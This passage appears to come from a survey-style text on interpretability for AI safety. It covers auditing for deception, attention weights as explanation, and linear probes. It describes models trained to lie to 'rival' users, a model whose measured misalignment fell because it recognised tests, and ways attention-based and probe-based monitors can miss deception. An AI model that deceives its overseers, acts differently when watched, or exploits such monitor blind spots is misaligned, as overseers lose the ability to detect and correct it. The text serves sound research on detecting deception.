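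Smith and colleagues doubt that a single true set of concepts exists. Different sets can still be useful for many purposes, just as two maps of a city can both be useful even if they divide it into different districts. But someone who finds no concept of deceiving users in one dictionary could be wrong to infer that the model has none.

### The difficulty of showing that something is absent

An auditor has good evidence of a deceptive mechanism if she finds a feature that becomes active when a model lies, and suppressing it makes the model tell the truth. If she searches the whole dictionary of features and finds no such feature, the value of that result depends on how likely she was to find one if it existed.

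Let her initial estimate of the probability that the model is deceptive be 10%. Let $c$ be the probability that her search would find a deceptive mechanism if there were one, and assume that it never produces a false alarm. After an unsuccessful search, the probability that the model is deceptive is

$$\frac{0.1\,(1-c)}{0.1\,(1-c) + 0.9}$$

The probability falls to about 0.1% if $c$ is 99%, and to about 1.1% if $c$ is 90%. If $c$ is only 20%, the probability is still about 8.2%, so the search has barely changed her estimate. An auditor who doesn't know $c$ can't tell which of these probabilities applies.

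Neither the percentage of variance that an autoencoder explains nor the percentage of features that someone has labelled is an estimate of $c$. A deceptive mechanism might occupy a small part of the model and rarely be active, so an explanation could cover almost everything else and still miss it.

Model organisms offer a more direct way to estimate $c$. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and other researchers who didn't know the goal acted as auditors and tried to discover it. If auditors succeeded in 18 of 20 such exercises, they could estimate $c$ at 90% for hidden goals of that type.

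The success rate estimated from blind audits might not apply to deception that nobody planted. Researchers choose which goals to plant and how to train them into the model, which could make those goals easier to find. A capable model might also represent its plans in a way that existing tools can't read. Blind audits still let researchers measure how often a search succeeds under known conditions, which a list of interpretable features doesn't.

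### Would a nearly complete explanation be enough?

Researchers could explain 99.9% of a model and still miss a harmful mechanism, depending on what the percentage measures. Suppose the mechanism acts on one prompt in 100,000. An explanation that ignores it completely could still predict the model's behaviour correctly on 99.999% of prompts.

In a better version of the proposal, researchers would build a replacement model from only the parts they understand, check that it works nearly as well as the original, and use it instead. A deceptive mechanism confined to the omitted 0.1% could then do no harm, even if nobody found it.

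This would be a real improvement, but it depends on how well researchers understand the parts they keep. Replacing a hidden state with an autoencoder's reconstruction removes the error term, but the exact strengths of the active features can still carry information missing from their labels. A feature labelled "polite request" might also respond to signs of a test. Many individually harmless rules could also combine to produce harmful behaviour. To rule this out, researchers would have to replace each feature's strength with the value predicted from its description and then show that the model still works.

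Researchers can't yet explain nearly enough of a model to show that it is safe. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks, but says that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the most demanding tests researchers can devise, so they have to measure progress with weaker ones. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an earlier discussion among researchers, includes the objection that existing explanations don't account for much of models' performance.

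The proposal also has an economic problem, because a replacement much less capable than the original would improve safety only if developers were willing to use it.

### The dispute over full reverse engineering

Nanda once hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. By 2025 he no longer expected interpretability to find deceptive AI reliably. He thought that people who did expect this recognised the deep flaws in tests of a model's behaviour but underestimated similar flaws in methods for examining its internals. He still considered interpretability worth pursuing as one layer of protection among several. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin (2025), he suggested that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be helpful if other techniques caught what was missed.

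The value of such a layer depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the other layers. Suppose a text monitor misses 20% of deceptive episodes and an activation monitor misses 40%. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 8%. If the activation monitor misses every episode that the text monitor misses, together they still miss 20%. An imperfect internal signal can therefore be worth having, but developers need to measure how often both monitors miss the same episodes.

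On December 1, 2025, Nanda and colleagues at DeepMind announced that they had moved from complete reverse engineering to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They now start with a safety problem and try the simplest methods first. They measure progress on a "proxy task", a test they can run on current models that should indicate progress on the larger problem.

Their main example comes from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When a team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the hidden states, the rate rose to about 8%. The team made the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. This improved the test without coming close to a full explanation of the model, although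 Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that it's hard to rule out that such a change is a side effect of the intervention.

Nanda and colleagues argue that near-complete reverse engineering is still far off. The reconstruction error of autoencoders shows no sign of disappearing. Models can also compensate when researchers remove a component, which makes the component look less important than it is. Modern agents add complexity because they use tools and act over many steps. The team doesn't say that others should abandon the larger goal, and it still considers autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. But when researchers already know what they want to study, the team recommends building a dataset for that purpose.

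Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was expressing a personal view, thinks giving up on full understanding would be a mistake. He compares partial methods to fixing software by changing settings until it works. Someone who doesn't know why the fix worked can't tell when it will stop working. Future AI systems will probably differ a lot from current ones, so Gao wants knowledge that will still apply to them.

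He also disputes the idea that researchers can't measure progress towards full explanations. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model using a circuit (a set of connected components) containing more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team has since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The team tested these circuits by replacing everything outside them with average values.

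The comparison is less favourable than it looks, because Gao's team trained new models to have simpler circuits. Gao thinks the technique could be extended to existing models, but this is a guess. He also admits that randomly chosen neurons in the new models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the selected circuits. The work shows that small parts of specially built models can be simple enough to understand, but not that researchers can explain everything in a commercial model.

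A commenter on Gao's post objects that no person could fully understand a model, even in principle, because an AI system absorbs more of the world's detail than anyone could hold in mind. Gao might settle for being able to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. The commenter replies that even a perfect answer would require an argument that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates it. This objection is strong against certainty but weaker against Gao's research, because an explanation can make an auditor more confident without excluding every possibility. The commenter also wants work on full explanations to continue.

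*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, however, argues that researchers who judge every method against simpler alternatives will keep whatever improves the score, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. Nanda and colleagues partly anticipate this problem, warning that a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by catching only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" while missing strategic deception. They also point out that a proxy task can test understanding directly, as the search for a hidden goal does.

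Anthropic has since moved in a similar direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main aim had been to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the preceding year, it had shifted substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misalignment that isn't stated in a model's output and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey considers this work urgent because models' written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring, and because recent incidents involving AI agents have created a need for forensic investigations. The team still does basic research on how models think and generalise.

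These changes of direction don't prove that a full explanation of a model is unattainable, because they are decisions about where research will be most useful soon. But no laboratory can currently use a full explanation to certify that a model is safe, so a developer deciding whether to deploy an agent this year has to work with partial evidence from the model's internals.

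## Do attention weights show why a model answered as it did?

Attention weights alone don't establish why a model answered as it did, even though they look like the easiest internal signal to read. If a head puts 0.6 of its weight on "Rome" just before the model predicts "Italy", the model may well have predicted "Italy" because of "Rome", but confirming that requires other evidence.

### What an attention weight measures

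An attention head makes three lists of numbers for each token, called the query, the key and the value, by multiplying the token's hidden state by three different matrices. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give the standard formula for what the head does with them:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

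The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the tokens' queries, keys and values, and $d$ is the length of each query. To process "of" in "Rome is the capital of", the head multiplies the query for "of" by each token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get one score per token. It divides the scores by $\sqrt{d}$ because longer queries and keys tend to produce larger scores, which would push nearly all the weight onto one token. The softmax turns the scaled scores into attention weights, and the head adds up the tokens' values, each multiplied by its weight.

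The weights therefore depend only on the queries and keys, while the head's output also depends on the values. Suppose a head compares two tokens and their scaled scores are 2.2 and 0, so the weights are about 0.9 and 0.1. If the first token's value has length 0.1 and the second's has length 5, their contributions have these lengths:

$$0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$$

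A token with a ninth of another token's attention weight can contribute more than five times as much to the head's output. Even a large contribution might not affect the answer, because later layers may not use it or another head may cancel it.

A heavily weighted token may also be uninformative. Many heads put a disproportionate share of their weight on the first few tokens of a text, called attention sinks, whatever those tokens mean. A head's weights must sum to one, so they have to go somewhere even when no earlier token is useful. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) gives an example from LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small open-weight model from Meta. When the researchers measured how attention declines with distance, tokens 100 positions back appeared to get 3.7 times as much attention as tokens 5 positions back.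 Dangal and Shakya traced this to sampled positions that coincided with the start of the text, and left that distance out of their analysis.

A model also produces many sets of attention weights for each prompt. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144. Averaging them can hide a head that matters, and people who pick the most convincing one may just be choosing the one that fits what they already believe.

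Finally, attention weights apply to positions in the text, and the hidden state at a position can contain information from other words. After a few layers, the hidden state at "capital" may contain information that earlier heads moved there from "Rome". A later head that puts all its weight on "capital" could then be retrieving information about Rome, even though highlighting the prompt by attention weight would make Rome look irrelevant to that head.

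### The dispute of 2019

Before 2019, researchers often presented attention weights as explanations without testing whether they explained the model's answers. Jain and Wallace (2019) tested this in *Attention is not Explanation*, using tasks that included classifying film reviews, diagnosing patients from hospital notes and answering questions. They mostly used an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions and then applies a single attention layer.

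They first compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which shows how much the prediction would respond to a small change in the word's representation, and the change in the prediction when they deleted the word. They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDB film reviews, the average correlation was about 0.37 with the gradient and 0.30 with deletion. When the task was to tell hockey posts from baseball posts, the correlation with the gradient was only about 0.1.

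Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while keeping everything else in the network fixed. In one negative review, the network put a lot of weight on "waste", in the phrase "what a waste of time", and scored the review 0.01 on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). They found a very different set of weights that emphasised "was" and gave the same score. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the score by only 0.006. They found similar alternatives for many other texts, but not all. When the network classified a patient as having diabetes, for instance, changing the weights usually changed the prediction, perhaps because a few words in the notes were decisive.

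Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, independently tested whether attention weights rank the inputs to the attention layer by importance, which is a weaker requirement than explaining the whole decision. They set some of the weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Zeroing the highest weight usually had more effect than zeroing a random one, but in the vast majority of cases it didn't change the decision.

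They then removed items one at a time until the decision changed. If attention ranks items well, removing them in order of their weights should change the decision after few removals. Ranking them by gradient often took fewer. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the gradient ranking was faster at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking. In models without this mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Jain and Wallace found a similar pattern. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processed each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Both results suggest that mixing information across words was a large part of the problem.

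Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights proved less than it seemed to, because they had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them and so could choose combinations the network might never produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a complete second model to make the same predictions as the original while keeping its attention as different as possible. They found alternatives, but according to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), these didn't perform as reliably as the weights the original model had learned. In a later test, reported in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022), the method didn't produce different attention for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows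 from another.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation doesn't have to be the only possible one. For example, the film-review network may have used its weight on "waste" even if a weight on "was" would have given the same score. Jain and Wallace had acknowledged that a prediction might have several reasonable explanations.

This reply refutes the claim that attention can never explain anything. But it doesn't justify the usual reading of highlighted text, which is that the model would have answered differently if its attention had been on other words. The experiments showed that this was often false.

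### Plausible and faithful explanations

Part of the disagreement came from two standards for a good explanation. An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to people, and faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its output. Highlighting "waste" in a negative review is plausible because a person would also consider the word important, but it is faithful only if the model relied on that word. A faithful explanation can also be implausible, for example if the model relied on the length of the review.

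A monitor needs explanations that are faithful to how the model reached its answer. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is worse than none if it leads an auditor to stop looking. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) describes a method for training models to put little attention on chosen tokens while still relying on them. If those tokens revealed a job applicant's sex, an auditor who looked only at the weights could wrongly conclude that the model had ignored it.

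Researchers usually test faithfulness in two ways. In a comprehensiveness test, they remove the supposedly important words and check whether the output changes a lot. In a sufficiency test, they keep those words, remove others, and check whether the output stays much the same. But removing a word may have little effect even if the model uses it. For example, a review might contain both "waste" and "awful", either of which is enough for a negative verdict. Deleting words, as both tests do, can also create texts unlike anything the model saw in training.

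### Tests on modern language models

The classifiers tested in 2019 had one attention layer and chose from a few categories. Researchers have since applied similar tests to decoder-only models, the type used in current chatbots.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested attention from the last layer of two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They blanked out words at random, with probabilities based on each word's importance score, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They kept the same number of words on average for every scoring method, because earlier tests had favored methods that kept more of the text.

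Averaged over five datasets, the last layer's attention did about as well on comprehensiveness as random scores did, with 0.768 against 0.779 on one model and 0.507 against 0.499 on the other. It did better than random on sufficiency, with 0.493 against 0.427 on the first model and 0.461 against 0.365 on the second. Attention therefore picked out words that helped to preserve the output, but removing those words did about as much damage as removing words chosen at random. The gradient-based methods weren't consistently good either, so attention's poor result partly reflects how difficult the task is.

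In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) avoided much of the uncertainty of such tests by building cases where the right explanation was known. In one example, they asked a model where the football club Newport County is headquartered and gave it a document falsely placing the club in Ankara. The model's answer from memory was "Newport", so if it answered "Ankara", it must have used the document. A good explanation should highlight the document more in that case than when the model answers from memory.

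The team tried several methods on five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. One highlighted the text according to the attention weights of the most influential head in the last layer. Knowing these highlights removed only about 9% of the uncertainty over whether the model had used the document or its memory. An established gradient method did equally badly. Masking each word in turn and measuring the effect typically removed about 20%, though the results varied a lot.

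A fourth method also displayed attention weights, but searched all the layers for the head that did most to favour the model's answer over the competing one. Its highlights removed about 16.5% of the uncertainty in the same test, and 24.9% when the task was to tell which of two documents the model had used. This suggests that attention weights are more informative once researchers know which head matters. However, the comparison may overstate how well the method works, because the choice of head depended on whether the model had answered from the document or from memory, which the highlights were supposed to reveal. With long documents, both attention methods tended to highlight the earlier document even when the model had used the later one.

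### Increasing attention to see whether behaviour follows

If attention to certain tokens helps a model, increasing it should help more, at least up to a point. Dangal and Shakya tested this with function tokens, meaning articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. One hypothesis is that these tokens carry information from earlier parts of a sentence to later ones.

The researchers found some evidence for the hypothesis in OPT-1.3B, another small open-weight model. When they replaced the prepositions in the 50 tokens before a target word, the word's probability fell by 0.094, compared with 0.063 when they replaced the same number of random content words. They found no such consistent difference in GPT-2.

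For the main experiment, they added a fixed bonus to the score of every function token just before the softmax:

$$\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + B\right)$$

$B$ is the bonus for function tokens and zero for all others. The researchers applied the bonus in every head and layer, with values up to 2. A bonus of 2 multiplies a function token's weight by about 7.4 relative to tokens without the bonus. The weight itself grows by less, because other function tokens get the same bonus and the weights must sum to one.

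Before looking at behaviour, the researchers checked that attention had moved. With the largest bonus, average attention at function tokens five positions back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. These are relative increases of 16% and 24%, not shares of each model's total attention.

The researchers then measured whether the bonus reduced the loss of performance with distance, an outcome that the paper defines only loosely.

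| Model | Repeat runs | Effect of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Up to 2.8 percentage points better at short distances and 1.5 worse at longer ones; about zero overall |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Up to 5 percentage points worse |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's processing without controlling it. They think function tokens matter because of the information in their hidden states, which extra attention can't improve. In a separate experiment, adding commas did less damage than adding random content words. At a distance of 80 tokens, the commas lowered the target word's probability in GPT-2 by 0.007, while the content words lowered it by 0.029. But the commas went between neighbouring content words, roughly where clauses might divide, and the content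 words went in random places, so position may explain part of the difference.

The failure of the bonus is good evidence against the simple rule that more attention means more influence, but weaker evidence about attention in general. The researchers confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the disappointing results were at 40 to 90 tokens, where attention sinks might have absorbed the bonus. They also applied the bonus to every head, so harmful changes in some heads could have hidden a benefit in a few others. The result for LLaMA-3.2-3B comes from only two runs.

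Another of their arguments is less convincing. They tested whether models could recall an invented name from a passage containing three similar ones. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above the others in 84% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. The researchers say this is the opposite of what one would expect from the decline in attention. But attention declines more steeply in LLaMA-3.2-1B, so its recall should be worse if attention matters. Their stronger evidence is that both models' recall improved with distance while attention fell, but this isn't decisive because increasing the distance also changed the spacing between the names.

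### Removing individual heads

Researchers can get more specific evidence by removing one head at a time. Kadem and Zheng describe how Michel and colleagues did this in 2019 with the 144 heads of BERT, an earlier language model from Google, and found that most of the heads contributed little to performance.

Removing attention heads one at a time may understate their importance, since a model can compensate for a missing component. If two heads both copy information about Rome to the end of the prompt, removing either one may do little harm, but removing both could change the model's answer.

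Other heads have a large effect. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) cites 2025 work that found safety-related behaviour concentrated in a small group of heads. Removing those heads made the model significantly less safe.

This is causal evidence about the heads, but not specifically about their attention weights, because removing a head removes both its choice of tokens and the information it takes from them. Researchers can separate the two by changing the weights while keeping the token information fixed, as Jain and Wallace did, or by doing the reverse. In one version of their test, Huang and Chan keep the original weights but alter the tokens' content, so any change in the output comes mainly from the information the heads move.

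### Predicting a behaviour without explaining it

Attention weights might be useful for monitoring even if they don't explain behaviour. For example, a hallucination alarm only needs a measurement that reliably differs between accurate and invented statements, whether or not the measured weights caused the invention. The same distinction between predicting an output and causing it arises for probes.

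One such detector, which Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares a model's attention to the prompt with its attention to the text it has already generated. In simplified form, each head's ratio is

$$\frac{\text{attention to the prompt}}{\text{attention to the prompt} + \text{attention to generated text}}$$

Suppose a model is summarising a report. A head that places 0.8 of its attention on the report and 0.2 on the words the model has already written has a ratio of 0.8. If the ratio falls to 0.3 in the middle of a sentence, the model may be continuing from its own words and no longer drawing on the report. The detector is a classifier trained on labelled examples to combine the ratios from different heads.

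A detector like this has to keep working when the task changes, and there is some reason to doubt that one method will suit every task. Sorokoletova and colleagues report that Hajji and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of condensing attention weights into features for detecting hallucination and found that the best one depended on the type of hallucination.

Sorokoletova and colleagues' experiment shows how an attention-based detector could fail after such a change. They gave Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, 2,397 harmful requests, about half in prose and half in verse. They condensed the model's attention into 72 features and trained classifiers on them. The classifiers distinguished verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy, but within each style they predicted whether the model's response would be unsafe with only about 66% accuracy and an AUROC of about 0.71.

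The two styles also differed in how often the responses were unsafe. The published counts imply that, on the mixed set, a detector that recognised only style would catch 82% of the unsafe responses with a false-alarm rate of 37%, for an AUROC of 0.72. On prompts in a single style, it would give every prompt the same score and its AUROC would be 0.5, so the mixed-set figures alone could wrongly suggest that it had learned something about safety. The team avoided this mistake by testing each style separately.

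### What attention is useful for

Attention weights are a good source of hypotheses about why a model answered as it did. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* notes that they can help to diagnose a faulty model when people already know which parts of the input it should use. For example, if a model that diagnoses pneumonia puts most of its weight on the name of the hospital, this suggests that the diagnosis depends on the name. To confirm it, the developers should change the name and see whether the diagnosis changes.

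The weights can also serve as inputs to a detector, provided its developers measure its errors on the kind of text it will be used on. A hallucination detector for medical summaries needs to be tested on labelled medical summaries, because its success on news articles could depend on the style of those articles.

The evidence doesn't support using attention weights to conclude that a model is behaving safely. Suppose a coding agent is about to delete a file, and its attention heads put almost no weight on the instruction not to delete it. The agent may still have used the instruction, through a token with a small weight and a large value vector or through a later token that already carried the information. A large weight on the instruction wouldn't show that the agent was going to obey it either, since an agent looking for a way around the instruction would also need to read it.

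## What does a successful probe on hidden states establish?

A probe that scores well on new cases establishes that a simple formula can recover some property from a model's hidden states. Separate evidence is needed to show that the probe measures the property it is named after and that the model uses that property when it generates text, although people often take the score to show both.

### Training a probe

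Suppose the company with the coding agent wants to tell from the agent's hidden states whether its instructions protect the file it is about to change. Engineers collect several hundred tasks and label each task 1 if the file is protected and 0 if it isn't. They run the agent on every task and save the hidden state at one layer and one position, such as the last token before the agent acts. They don't change the agent's weights.

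The engineers then fit a formula that turns each hidden state into a probability:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ is a single number. The probe multiplies each number in $h$ by the matching weight, adds up the products and adds $b$. The function $\sigma$ converts the total into $p$, a number between 0 and 1. For example, if $h$ is (2, −1, 0.5), $w$ is (1.2, 0.4, −0.6) and $b$ is −0.5, the total is 1.2 and $p$ is about 0.77.

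Training chooses the $w$ and $b$ that minimise the average of

$$-\left[\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\right]$$

where $y$ is the label. With $p$ at 0.77, this penalty is 0.26 if the file is protected and 1.46 if it isn't. Most researchers also penalise large weights, which discourages the probe from relying heavily on quirks of a few examples. A probe of this kind is linear, but some researchers use a small neural network instead.

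A probe's performance on its training cases means very little. A hidden state in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, so a linear probe trained on 700 cases can fit almost any labels perfectly, even random ones. The engineers therefore leave some cases out of training and measure the AUROC on those. If all the cases come from the same few prompt templates, a probe with a high AUROC may still do worse on tasks with different wording.

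### Did the probe learn the task by itself?

Hidden states contain a great deal of information about the input, and a flexible probe with enough training data could compute the answer from that information. For example, a large network trained on the agent's hidden states might learn to interpret the file instructions even if the agent had never done so.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this danger. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. A probe could do well by recognising the word and memorising its usual tag. They therefore trained the same kind of probe on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them.

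Hewitt and Liang call the difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task selectivity.

| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network was barely better than the linear probe at the real task but much better at memorising random labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer's small advantage in accuracy may have come from making individual words easier to recognise.

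Other researchers agreed that probes need a baseline but criticised control tasks. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, whereas a control task always gives it the same tag. The best strategy for a control task is therefore pure memorisation, which makes the task unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probing method reached 74.48% on random tags. This would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the amount of information needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, which is smaller when the property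 is easier to extract.

Researchers still use control tasks, and can design them around a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a chain of thought will let a model succeed when researchers patch them into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which keeps the link between position and success but removes any other link between the states and the labels. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

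Training a probe on random labels can show how well it can memorise, but not whether it has found the intended property or another one that always accompanies it in the data. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that high selectivity (much higher accuracy on the real labels than on random ones) indicates that the hidden states genuinely encode the target property.

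### When two properties have the same labels

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game to isolate this problem. The system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user claims to be either an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should give an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. It answers with a single letter, using a code that changes on every trial, so the letter itself doesn't reveal the bit.

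| User | True bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe on ally cases, where the model is honest. The labels for "true bit" and "prescribed answer" are identical in all of these cases, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. A second researcher training a probe for the prescribed answer would use the same hidden states and labels, and would get the same $w$ and $b$. Neither researcher could tell from the training data whether the probe detects the true bit or the prescribed answer.

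The two names make opposite predictions about rival cases. Let $s_1$ be the probe's score on a random rival case where the true bit is 1, and $s_0$ its score on one where the true bit is 0. As a truth probe, its AUROC is

$$A_{\text{truth}} = P(s_1 > s_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_1 = s_0)$$

The prescribed answer is 1 exactly when the true bit is 0, so judging the same scores against the prescribed answer swaps the two groups:

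$$A_{\text{answer}} = P(s_0 > s_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_1 = s_0)$$

One of $s_1 > s_0$, $s_0 > s_1$ and $s_1 = s_0$ must happen, so

$$A_{\text{truth}} + A_{\text{answer}} = 1$$

On rival cases, a truth probe with an AUROC of 0.1 is also a prescribed-answer probe with an AUROC of 0.9. This follows from the labels, so it holds for any model and layer.

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B on the game with reinforcement learning, rewarding true answers to allies and false answers to rivals. The trained model lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. Across three training runs, final-layer probes trained only on ally cases had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on new rival cases. Probes trained on both ally and rival cases, labelled with the true bit, had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same hidden states.

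The 1.000 shows that a linear probe could still find the true bit, which rules out the explanation that training had taught the model to hide the truth or stop representing it. The 0.006 alone was reason to doubt that explanation, because a probe with no information about the bit would score about 0.5, and reversing the ally-trained probe's scores would give 0.994.

The results also varied by layer. In one training run, the ally-trained probe still worked as a truth probe at layer 16, but its AUROC was 0.354 at layer 26 and 0.008 at layer 27. Aliasing did not always reverse the scores, either. Two other models learned to give rivals the same answer every time, regardless of the true bit, and their ally-trained probes had truth AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. When two properties have identical labels in the training data, the labels don't determine which property the probe tracks, and the outcome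 depends on the model.

### How far the secret-bit result reaches

The probe trained on both kinds of case had more training data as well as separated labels. It learned from about 700 examples, while the ally-trained probe learned from about 350, and Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers. More ally cases couldn't have determined which label the probe learned, because the two labels are identical in those cases, but it is unclear how much of the improvement from 0.006 to 1.000 came from separating them.

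A more serious limit is that the prompt states the bit, so the successful probe may be reading a copy carried forward from the prompt rather than anything the model worked out or believes. In a second game, Jayabahu made the model infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. On a version of Gemma 2 9B instructed to deceive rivals, the probe trained on both kinds of case did no better than chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. In the original game, it had reached 1.000 by layer 4. The delay suggests that the probe was detecting a computed result. But this model lied in only some of its rival trials, and three attempts to train a model to lie selectively about an inferred bit failed.

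The answers were also single letters, so the experiment doesn't test whether the solution works for long conversations. The solution also requires labelled examples of deception, which a developer may not have for a model with no known cases of deception.

In less artificial data, two labels may agree most of the time without agreeing always. Suppose a researcher wants to detect lying but labels each case by whether the prompt told the model to lie. Half the prompts ask for honesty and half for a lie. If the model lies in a share $d_h$ of the honest half and $d_d$ of the deceptive half, the two labels agree in a share

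$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-d_h) + d_d\right]$$

of all cases. With one mild instruction to deceive, Gemma 2 9B lied in 89% of the deceptive half and never in the honest half, so $\gamma$ was 94.5%. Researchers can calculate this without looking at a single hidden state. If $\gamma$ is 95%, they should expect to need about 500 cases to find 25 where the labels differ, and those 25 are the only ones that can show which label the probe follows.

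Researchers can also create such cases by editing the input. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which concerns models that control robots, calls a property weakly decodable if a probe works on new data of the same kind, and strongly decodable if the same probe also gives the right answer after the input is changed. For example, replacing an instruction about a red mug with one about a blue bowl exposes a probe that relied on the mug. The engineers with the file probe could similarly keep a task the same and remove only the sentence that protects the file.

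### Refitting a probe can create a false difference

Researchers who compare prompts or versions of a model often train a new probe for each, which Jayabahu shows can mislead. He gave Llama 3.1 8B fifteen differently worded instructions to deceive rivals in a simpler version of the game, in which the model answers with the bit itself. He trained one probe on ally cases under a reference wording and applied it, without retraining, to the other fourteen wordings. For comparison, he also trained a new probe on ally cases under each of those fourteen.

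The refitted probes had truth AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival cases, while the frozen probe's ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. Under one wording, both the refitted and frozen probes were perfect on held-out ally cases, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe scored 0.986. The model and its hidden states were the same in both measurements, so the difference came entirely from the probes. A low score from a refitted probe therefore does not by itself show that a wording made the model conceal the truth.

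A frozen probe isn't always the better choice. When Jayabahu applied frozen probes from the game with a stated bit to the game with an inferred bit, the AUROC on one model fell as low as 0.282, though refitted probes reached 1.000. He recommends reporting both frozen and refitted results. If they disagree, researchers can't yet attribute the difference to a change in the model.

### Removing a property to see whether the model uses it

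Like attention weights, a probe can support an alarm even if the model doesn't use the property the probe measures. Evidence that the model uses that property to misbehave would still be valuable. The model couldn't then lose the property and keep misbehaving in the same way, so there would be reason to expect the property to remain connected to the hazard.

One test for use is to remove the property from the hidden state and see what changes. If $d$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, and $\mu$ is the average hidden state, the operation given in *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) is

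$$h' = h - \left[(h-\mu)\cdot d\right]d$$

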